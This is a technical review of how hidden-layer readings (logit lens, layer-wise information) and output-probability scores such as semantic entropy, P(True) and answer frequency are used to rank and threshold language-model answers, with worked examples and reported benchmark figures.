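# Hidden-layer trajectories and final-output probabilities as uncertainty signals for ranking language-model answers

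## Hidden layers, output probabilities and answer ranking

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes, for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program writes an answer by repeatedly drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs. Some will be wrong, and the wrong ones often read as smoothly as the right ones. Research on uncertainty quantification tries to assign a number to each answer so that users can judge how far to trust it.

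An uncertainty score can be computed from the model's output or from its hidden layers. An output score uses only the final token probabilities or the sampled text, while a layer score uses the vectors that the model computes at several of its layers. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue for layer scores in *Beyond Surface Statistics* because a score based on the final probabilities alone can obscure differences between answers that are still detectable in the hidden layers, particularly when the questions change. They present this as an empirical claim. Layer scores also require access to the model's internals, which closed commercial interfaces don't provide.

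### From hidden state to answer probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the architecture as a vector to which one layer after another adds something. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Each layer then computes an update in two steps. An attention block mixes in information from the vectors of the same and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms the result for each token separately. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the whole update in one line:

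$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer adds. The sequence of hidden states from the first layer to the last is the token's layer trajectory. The term also covers a sequence of numbers read from those states, such as one probability per layer. A model with 32 layers produces 32 updated vectors for every token, so a two-token answer has 64.

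In the output layer, the model rescales the last hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one raw number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies run from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to over 250,000 in BLOOM. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

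An answer usually has more than one token, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the question and the earlier answer tokens already in view:

$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q)\times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1)\times \dots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

Suppose the question is where the Statue of Liberty stands, and the model splits "New York" into two tokens. After the question, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.80. The program appends "New" and runs the model again, and the model now gives "York" 0.90 and "Jersey" 0.08. The answer "New York" therefore has a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, and "New Jersey" has 0.80 × 0.08 = 0.064. People usually add logarithms instead of multiplying (−0.22 and −0.11 make −0.33, the logarithm of 0.72), which avoids the tiny numbers that long answers produce. The product has two drawbacks. It shrinks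 as answers get longer, and it is split between wordings of the same answer, such as "New York", "New York City" and "NYC".

The model computes its output probabilities from the last hidden state, so the hidden states hold at least as much information as the probabilities. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of the field on this ordering. It illustrates the ordering with a maths question put to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The sampled answers were wrong but agreed with each other, so a score based on disagreement would not have detected the error, while the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This example does not test whether hidden states are more useful for ranking answers. Any extra information they hold may not concern correctness, and a simple score may not be able to extract it.

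### Reading a prediction from an earlier layer

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the output layer to any of them, a technique called the logit lens. For example, passing the hidden state after layer 10 through the final rescaling, the unembedding matrix and the softmax gives next-token probabilities for that layer. Belrose and colleagues note that this assumes the remaining layers add nothing. Repeating the procedure at each layer shows how a token's probability rises or falls with depth. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, warns against overinterpreting the results, because later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token at layer 10, and information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

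The lens is weakest at early layers. Training fits the output layer only to the last hidden state, and earlier states may encode the same content differently. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. They also averaged each vocabulary item's probability under the lens and at the final layer, and the two sets of averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by 0.0068 bits. To correct the early readings, their tuned lens learns a matrix and an offset for each layer that bring its reading as close as possible to the final prediction.

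Even with a better lens, early-layer predictions favor common tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models continuing Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with 33% at the final layer. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early top-ranked tokens. A low early probability for a correct answer may therefore mean only that the answer isn't a common word.

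### Which answers count as correct

An admissible answer is one that counts as correct, and how to judge this depends on the answer format. Exact match is enough for multiple-choice questions, but free text requires a comparison of meaning. For example, Liang and colleagues point to "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer written differently. Researchers compare meanings by checking whether each text implies the other, measuring how close the two are in a numerical representation, or asking another language model to judge. They use the same comparison to merge sampled responses into an answer pool, the set of distinct answers found for one question. If ten responses read "NYC" six times, "New York City" three times and "Boston" once, the pool contains two answers.

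The choice of correctness criterion can change how well a ranking score appears to perform. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) checked their labels for short factual answers against 1,080 hand-marked ones. They estimated that exact match recognised only 19–40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. Their language-model judge recognised practically all of them but also accepted some wrong answers (up to 9% of those it accepted). Under exact match, a score that ranked "NYC" first could be penalised even when that answer was correct. Liang and colleagues note that papers often don't state their criterion and compare results obtained under different ones.

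### Ranking within a question and across questions

Researchers usually evaluate a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Researchers normally compute it over all answers to all questions in a dataset.

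Gekhman and colleagues measure more directly how well a score ranks answers to the same question. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and take the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. One of their example questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. The table lists six candidate answers, each with two scores from Gemma 2 9B: the answer's token probability, and the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct.

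| Answer | Correct? | Token probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By token probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, which gives 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of a yes as the score. "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both scored 0.980. The researchers count this tie as a failure, which gives 5/8, whereas AUROC would count it as half a pair. This hand-picked example shows how the count works but is useful for little else. "Volvo Buses" did not appear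 in 1,000 sampled responses, so the researchers added it themselves.

Ranking answers across many questions differs from choosing among answers to one question. A help desk that wants to send its 50 shakiest answers of the day to a human can do well with a score that only detects hard questions, but that score can't help it choose among six answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a thought experiment, made concrete here with numbers. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 95 times in 100 and a hard one right 5 times in 100, and each answer's score is the model's success rate on that question, 0.95 or 0.05. Of the 10,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, 9,025 are ordered correctly, 950 tie and 25 are ordered wrongly, for an AUROC of 0.95. Yet the 950 ties are all the pairs that share a question,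 so the score is no better than chance at choosing between answers to the same question.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the point as a formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same question. In the example λ is 0.095, so the useless part hardly dents the total. Many studies collect a single answer per question. Then λ is zero, and the pooled figure cannot register how well a score ranks rival answers, however high it climbs.

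Real measurements also show this gap. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 30 responses per question from nine models on four reasoning benchmarks. Asking the model to rate its own response as 0 or 1 gave the smallest calibration error (the average mismatch between stated confidence and actual success rate), 0.005 after adjustment, but ranked the correct response higher in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. The probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the response was correct had a larger error, 0.030, but ordered 62.3% of the pairs correctly. Probes trained on hidden states can show the same gap. Bulut's probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on maths problems but only 0.496 within problems. However, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that favoured the correct answer in 74% of 73 same-question pairs.

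Two papers can report different within-question figures for the same score on the same answers if they weight questions differently. A question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong has no pairs of right and wrong answers, so it drops out. Gekhman and colleagues give each remaining question equal weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool the pairs, so a question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 right and 1 wrong contributes 29.

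### Prediction sets and changed questions

Instead of a single answer, a system can return a prediction set, which contains every answer whose score clears a threshold. To choose the threshold, a builder takes held-out questions with known answers and finds a level at which the set contains an admissible answer for a target share of them, such as 90%. Conformal prediction is the family of statistical methods that uses this procedure to give a guarantee about new questions. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) extended it to free text by sampling answers until a calibrated stopping rule is met.

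A better ranking then produces smaller answer sets. To include a correct answer about the Volvo B58, a set built on token probability must also include "BMW", while the probe's set can contain only the correct answer. If the pool has no admissible answer, no threshold can produce a set that contains one.

The guarantee depends on new questions coming from the same source as the held-out ones. A change in the source is called distribution shift. For example, the builder may calibrate on law questions while users ask about physics, or the format or phrasing of the questions may change. Wang and colleagues test this case by calibrating on one academic subject and evaluating on another. Shift can make the ranking worse, so that wrong answers score above right ones. It can also change the scores without changing the ranking, which can make the old threshold unsuitable. Suppose correct law answers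 score around 0.7 and wrong ones 0.4, so a threshold of 0.6 works well. If correct physics answers score 0.5 and wrong ones 0.2, the ranking is still perfect, but the same threshold rejects every correct answer.

Building a layer score, or judging a claim that one works, means answering three questions. Do the hidden layers add information beyond the final probabilities and the sampled text? How does a layer score become a threshold that a system can apply to a new question? Do the ranking and the promised error rate hold when the new questions differ from the ones the builder had?

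## Sampling candidate answers and scoring them from the output

A score can rank only the sampled answers, so it can't help if the correct one is missing. The correct answer may also rank too low if the program counted it as several different answers.

### How many responses to sample

If the model gives an answer with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that $M$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^M$. An answer with a probability of 0.05 is missing from 60% of sets of 10 runs, 36% of sets of 20 and 8% of sets of 50. Wang and colleagues sample only 10 responses for free-text questions, 20 for questions with four options, and 50 for MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark where most questions have ten options.

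Some correct answers are so improbable that heavy sampling doesn't find them. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 responses for each of about 1,700 factual questions, and for 56% of the questions every response was wrong. When they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct who wrote various books, the last 200 draws added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found. Pools with no admissible answer also limit how low an error rate a prediction set can guarantee, which matters for the conformal threshold discussed later.

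The program can make sampling more or less random by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. For the earlier three-token vocabulary with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Raising the temperature therefore makes the program sample unlikely correct answers more often, but also more wrong ones, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

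Many programs also exclude the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.9, which Wang and colleagues combine with a temperature of 1, the program keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. In the example, the first two tokens total 0.91, so the program never samples the third. When the whole answer is one option letter, this cutoff can remove the correct option from every pool.

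### Turning responses into answers

Even multiple-choice responses can be hard to parse. Wang and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt and stop the model after one token, which should be the option letter. If the model starts with "The answer is", the output is just "The", which gives no usable vote. Longer responses avoid this but need a more careful parser. One that takes the first capital letter will count "A common mistake is to choose C" as a vote for A.

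The order of the options can also affect the votes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options and found that part of a model's agreement with itself came from the options' positions. If the options are shuffled between samples, each letter has to be mapped back to its original option before the votes are counted.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group free-text responses that imply each other. They check for this with a language model or a smaller model trained for such comparisons. Without grouping, a correct answer can lose its lead when its wording varies. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, with "NYC" twice, "New York City" twice, "New York" twice and "Boston" four times. If the program compares strings, "Boston" comes first, although six of the ten responses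 name New York.

Grouping responses by two-way implication can still split a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some responses gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. A looser comparison can merge answers that mean different things. The cancer drug sotorasib targets a protein variant called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answered G12D. A rule that merges similar-looking text could group them and count wrong responses as support for the right answer, or the reverse.

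### Scores from token probabilities

The simplest output score is the answer's own probability, which costs nothing extra if the program saves the token probabilities while sampling. To correct for length, researchers often take the $n$-th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of tokens:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\Big)^{1/n}$$

A four-token answer in which each token has probability 0.9 has a total probability of 0.66, so it ranks below a one-token answer with probability 0.7. After length normalisation, the four-token answer scores 0.9 and ranks higher. Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by this normalised probability, so it gives the same ranking, with lower values ranked higher.

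Normalising a sentence's probability for length can hide a very uncertain token. Suppose nine tokens in a ten-token sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a year, has 0.10. The model is close to guessing the year, but the normalised probability of the sentence is 0.79. For the same reason, Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, average over only the most uncertain tokens rather than all of them. In the tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues, where responses contained long chains of reasoning, the normalised probability correctly ordered 59.0% of pairs of responses to the same question.

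Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

$$H(q)=-\sum_{a}P(a \mid q)\,\log P(a \mid q)$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. It is summed over every answer, so it gives one number for the whole question and can't rank the individual answers. For option letters, one run of the model is enough, because a single next-token distribution gives the probability of every option. For free text, the program has to estimate the entropy from several sampled responses.

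A related score averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over the positions in one response. This score can differ between answers because each distribution depends on the tokens before it, but the entropy at a position does not depend on which token the program draws there. For example, "New York" and "New Jersey" get the same average entropy even if "York" is far more probable than "Jersey", because both answers are drawn from the same two distributions, one after the question and one after "New". With one-token answers, the score again depends only on the question.

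### Scores from comparing responses

Answer frequency needs no probabilities at all. It is the share of the $M$ responses that give an answer:

$$F(a)=\frac{\text{number of responses that give } a}{M}$$

Choosing the most frequent answer is known as self-consistency. The price is $M$ full responses where one would otherwise do.

Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to groups of responses with the same meaning:

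$$SE(q)=-\sum_{c}P(c \mid q)\,\log P(c \mid q)$$

Here $P(c \mid q)$ is the probability of group $c$, the sum of the probabilities of the responses in it. A discrete variant uses the group's share of the responses instead, so it needs only their text. The researchers draw ten responses per question. Comparing every pair in both directions would take up to 90 checks, but a program can stop comparing a response once it finds that response's group.

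Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, on trivia, general-knowledge, biomedical and maths questions. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer, reached 0.691. Like predictive entropy, semantic entropy gives every answer in the pool the same number. A single group's share can score individual answers, but in the discrete variant this share is just the answer frequency.

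### Asking the model whether an answer is right

For P(True), the program shows the model the question and one proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True":

$$P(\text{True})=P(\text{“True”} \mid q, a)$$

Some versions prompt the model for a 1 or a 0 and use the probability of the 1 as the score. This adds little computation when the model has just written the response, because the program can reuse the work already done on that text. Taubenfeld and colleagues put the addition at about 20 prompt tokens and one output token, compared with hundreds of tokens for a typical response in their tests.

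Asking the model to write out a confidence rating usually ranks answers less well. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, a rating from 0 to 100 ordered 56.1% of same-question pairs correctly, while P(True) was the best of their four scores. Gekhman and colleagues also chose P(True) over written ratings after early experiments. Written ratings can also be hard to parse. Ding could extract one for only 39 of 50 questions from a hard science exam.

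The performance of P(True) varies a lot between set-ups. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, where the prompt included a few worked examples and some alternative answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.698 and seemed to improve with model size.

The table sets out what each score needs. The last column is the one to check before using a score to choose between answers.

| Score | Needs | Cost beyond one response | Ranks answers to one question? |
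|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, normalised or not | token probabilities | none | yes |
| Predictive entropy | probabilities of all options, or several responses | none for option letters; otherwise further responses | no |
| Average token entropy | several probabilities per position | none | only partly |
| Answer frequency | text of $M$ responses | $M-1$ responses | yes |
| Semantic entropy | text of $M$ responses; probabilities optional | $M-1$ responses and the meaning checks | no |
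| P(True) | probability of one token | a short extra prompt per answer | yes |

### A pool of ten responses

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question ten times and picks A six times, B three times and C once. The correct answer is B. Scoring each answer by its frequency gives A 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, so A ranks first and a majority vote returns the wrong answer.

The ranking's accuracy depends on whether one counts distinct answers or responses. The three distinct answers form two pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The ranking places the correct answer, B, above C but below A, so it gets half of these pairs right. The ten responses form 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the ranking gets only the three that pair a B with the single C right, or 14%.

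The discrete semantic entropy of the pool is 0.90, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three answers (using natural logarithms). This is high enough to suggest that the question is risky. A system could use the entropy to decline to answer, but not to rank B above A.

P(True) can change the order because it scores each answer separately. If the model gives A 0.3, B 0.8 and C 0.2, B ranks first. A weighted vote, which adds up the responses' scores instead of counting the responses, also chooses B, with 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 against 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for A. B beats A in this vote only if its score is more than twice A's, because A has twice as many responses.

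Taubenfeld and colleagues tested a weighted vote of this kind, after rescaling the scores within each question. With P(True) as the weight, a vote over ten responses was on average as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6. When both methods used ten responses, the weighted vote improved accuracy by a relative 1.1%, so its main benefit was reaching the same accuracy with less computation.

### Learning from the whole sequence of output distributions

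All of these scores discard most of the model's output. A token probability of 0.5 could mean that one rival token has the other 0.5, or that dozens of tokens share it. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in a detector called LOS-Net. At each position of a response, LOS-Net takes the 1,000 highest probabilities, sorted by size, and the probability and rank of the token the model produced. A small transformer with about a million parameters processes this sequence and learns from labelled responses to predict whether the answer is correct.

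They trained and tested it on multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA), film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDB), and questions about film roles (Movies). The table gives AUROC for LOS-Net, for the best score that needs no training, and for the better of two networks given only the probability and rank of the generated tokens.

| Model and dataset | Best untrained score | Trained on produced tokens only | LOS-Net |
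|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.630 | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.620 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| Mistral-7B, Movies | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3-8B, IMDB | 0.730 | 0.887 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3-8B, Movies | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.774 |

LOS-Net scored highest in every row. On the film reviews, most of its gain came from training on labels, since the simpler networks scored nearly as well. On HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B, the simpler networks did no better than an untrained score, so the gain came from the fuller distributions. Each question contributed one response, so the figures only measure how well each method ranks responses to different questions.

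Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared LOS-Net only with methods that don't use the model's internals, and they named the missing hidden states as a limitation. In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) compared it with a layer score, which comes from a classifier trained on how a model's layers differ. They reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which isn't comparable with AUROC. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the layer score reached 72.8% on HotpotQA and 66.6% on Movies, while LOS-Net reached 59.0% on both.

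This comparison is weak evidence for using hidden layers, and it doesn't establish whether a well-trained output score performs worse than a probe. The LOS-Net figures are identical to two decimals whether the listed training set is HotpotQA, Movies or IMDB, which is implausible if the detector was retrained each time.

### What output scores can do without the layers

Output scores have strong practical advantages. All the scores described here except LOS-Net work without a training set of labelled answers. Answer probability takes a single run. Frequency and discrete semantic entropy need only the text of the answers, so they work with any commercial interface that allows repeated questions. Farquhar and colleagues used the discrete variant on GPT-4 when OpenAI exposed neither the model's probabilities nor its hidden states.

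Even LOS-Net can be used through some interfaces that return only the top few probabilities. Its results changed little when Bar-Shalom and colleagues cut the input from 1,000 probabilities per position to as few as 10, and OpenAI's interface offered up to 20 in May 2025. Scoring a response took a few hundred-thousandths of a second, while generating one with Mistral-7B took about two seconds. However, LOS-Net needs labels from the task at hand. It failed to beat the simple probability scores when applied to a new dataset or model without further training. After brief retraining on the new task, it beat the best of them in 15 of 18 cases with a new dataset and 15 of 18 with a new model.

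An untrained output score can also beat a trained probe. Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's final hidden state, and its AUROC was 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy. However, their probe used only one layer, so the comparison didn't test layer trajectories.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, found the reverse with a richer detector that reads nine middle layers. Across two models and four question sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.92, compared with 0.41 to 0.75 for perplexity, 0.55 to 0.74 for length-normalised entropy and 0.52 to 0.63 for semantic entropy. Unlike the output scores, the detector was trained on labelled questions from the same datasets.

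The sampling method may also have hurt semantic entropy in this comparison. Sharma and colleagues took all ten responses from one beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. An answer's frequency among such responses is a poor estimate of how often the model would give it in independent runs.

### Changes of wording and repeated errors

Rewording a prompt can change the probabilities of individual phrases without changing the total probability of their shared meaning. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt gives 0.20 and 0.40. Scoring the phrases separately would reverse their order, but a score for the group would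 not change because the total is 0.60 in both cases.

Grouping doesn't remove every effect of the prompt. In Dixon's experiments with economic and financial text, the grouped probabilities were largely stable under paraphrase but still depended on the order of the evidence in the prompt.

Errors that the model repeats are harder to detect, because every score based on disagreement counts agreement as evidence that an answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues intend semantic entropy to detect answers that change arbitrarily from run to run, and they exclude repeated errors from its scope. A misconception learned from the training data may produce the same wrong answer every time. Token probabilities have the same limitation. Medina and colleagues plotted Qwen2.5-7B's answers to trivia questions and found wrong ones even among those with below-median token entropy.

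Ding measured how common repeated errors are. In a university course, 53 participants sampled 50 responses per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025, for a total of 265,000 responses. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam with four options per question, and from the AIME mathematics competition. On GPQA, at least 80% of the largest model's responses agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Responses from GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but their majority answer was correct slightly more often, at 52% against 48% for the largest model.

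When participants asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 39% without the reasoning. Other output scores were not clearly better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for written confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the uncertainty ranges were so wide that the order could easily change.

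More sampling can't correct this kind of error. If the model in the ten-response example is really twice as likely to give A as B, sampling a thousand responses will only give a more precise estimate of that ratio. A second model may not help either. Ding also tested three Claude models from Anthropic, and the two smaller ones chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than expected by chance.

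## Scoring an answer by what each layer would predict

When a model gives the same wrong answer in almost every run, both the sampled responses and the final probabilities favour that answer. The predictions at earlier layers may still differ between that answer and the correct one. For example, the question might raise the probability of the correct answer from the middle layers onwards, but raise that of the wrong answer only at the end. Layer-wise information (LI) scores an answer by measuring how much seeing the question raises the answer's log-probability at each layer, then adding up the results.

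### Usable information

LI comes from work on how much an input helps a predictor of limited power. The standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show the problem with an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a real reader learns almost nothing from it. They therefore allow only a fixed set of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, and define usable information as

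$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average negative log-probability of $Y$ that any predictor in the set can achieve given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest that any predictor in the set can achieve without $X$.

Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase through processing. Decrypting a message adds no information, but it lets an ordinary reader use what was already there. Similarly, a later layer of a language model can make an answer easier to extract, even though all its input comes from earlier layers.

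Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a version for a single example, called pointwise V-information (PVI):

$$\text{PVI}(x\to y)=\log_2 g'[x](y)-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

Two fine-tuned copies of a model supply the probabilities. One copy, $g'$, learns from inputs and labels. The other, $g$, learns from the same labels paired with an empty string, so it learns only how common each label is. If half of a set of film reviews are positive, $g$ gives "positive" a probability of 0.5. If $g'$ gives it 0.9 for a positive review, the PVI is 0.85 bits. If $g'$ gives it only 0.25, the PVI is −1 bit, because the review made the correct label less likely.

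Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, PVI was about 3 bits higher on average for examples the model classified correctly than for those it got wrong. This doesn't show that PVI can detect wrong answers, because they computed it for the true label, and a model that classifies an example correctly has, by definition, given that label a high probability. To score an answer of unknown correctness, a program has to compute PVI for that answer instead of the true label.

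### Following the information through the layers

Kim, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, applied the same comparison at every layer of a model, without fine-tuning, to detect questions that a given passage doesn't answer. At each layer, they measured how much the passage raised the log-probability of the question's own tokens, and then summed over the layers. They tested Phi-3 models with 3.8 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama-3 model with 8 billion. The questions, half of them answerable, came from CoQA and QuAC, two collections of conversations about a passage, and from CondaQA, which tests negation.

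On all three datasets, the sum separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than P(True), semantic entropy or the final layer's value alone. Semantic entropy did badly because the models' answers varied little in this task. The information rose at some layers and fell at others, and CoQA had the lowest value at the final layer but the highest total. Leaving the final layer out of the sum still made the results worse.

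One example uses a children's story about a fish named Asta. The story contains the answer to "What was the name of the fish?" but not to "Were they excited?" The table lists the final layer's value and the sum for each question under three different instructions.

| Instruction added | Answerable: final layer | Answerable: sum | Unanswerable: final layer | Unanswerable: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
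| "Is this answerable?" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| "don't know" allowed | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| none | 1.2 | −6.8 | 0.2 | −7.7 |

The sum is lower for the unanswerable question in every row, while the final layer gives both questions the same value in the first row. But the gap between the questions is only 0.6 to 0.9, and removing the instruction lowers the sum by more than 6, so a threshold chosen with one instruction would be useless with another. The model also named the fish correctly when the sum was −6.8 and incorrectly when it was −0.7.

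Kim and colleagues list non-negativity among the properties of their measure. Xu and colleagues' proof of that property requires that the best predictor in the set is used and that the set includes predictors that can ignore the input. Kim and colleagues assume that the pretrained model is already optimal, but an unmodified model read through its own output layer is not guaranteed to be. Their measure could therefore be negative even when averaged over many questions.

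### From the question to the answer

Kim and colleagues' method computes one sum for each question, so the sum can't be used to rank the answers to that question. Wang and colleagues change what the program scores by replacing the passage with the question and the question with a sampled answer.

Let $x$ be the question and $y$ an answer with $T$ tokens. At layer $\ell$, the logit lens gives each answer token a probability, with the question and the earlier answer tokens in view. The first step is to average the negative log-probabilities:

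$$H_\ell(y\mid x)=-\frac{\log p_\ell(y_1\mid x)+\log p_\ell(y_2\mid x,y_1)+\dots+\log p_\ell(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})}{T}$$

Wang and colleagues call this an entropy, but it concerns one particular answer and doesn't average over all possible answers. It can therefore differ between "New York" and "New Jersey". The second step repeats the calculation without the question, which gives $H_\ell(y\mid\varnothing)$. The third step takes the difference, which is the layer's gain:

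$$I_\ell(x\to y)=H_\ell(y\mid\varnothing)-H_\ell(y\mid x)$$

A positive gain means that the question made the answer more likely at that layer. Anyone implementing this should check the order of the terms, because one line of Kim and colleagues' definition has them reversed. The last step adds the gains over a chosen set of layers $\mathcal{L}_s$, which by default includes all of them:

$$LI(x\to y)=\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_s} I_\ell(x\to y)$$

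In the earlier Statue of Liberty example, the model's final layer gave "New" a probability of 0.80 and "York" 0.90, for a mean negative log-probability of 0.16. Suppose that without the question the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.30, for a mean of 2.90. The final layer's gain is then 2.90 − 0.16 = 2.74.

### The last term is an output score

At the last layer, the logit lens is simply the model's own output layer, so its probabilities are the ordinary output probabilities. The last gain therefore simplifies to

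$$I_L(x\to y)=\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid\varnothing)}$$

where $L$ is the last layer. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer, with the model's probability for the answer under an empty prompt standing in for the answer's overall probability. Dividing by $T$ gives the value per token. In the example, the answer's probability rises from 0.003 to 0.72, a factor of 240. The logarithm of 240 is 5.48, and half of that is 2.74, as before.

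This last term can be computed without hidden states, using any interface that returns the probabilities of a supplied answer, with one run that includes the question and one that doesn't. LI differs from plain answer probability by subtracting a baseline and adding earlier layers, so if LI performs better, the baseline alone could be responsible. Testing whether the earlier layers help requires comparing LI with its own last term, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

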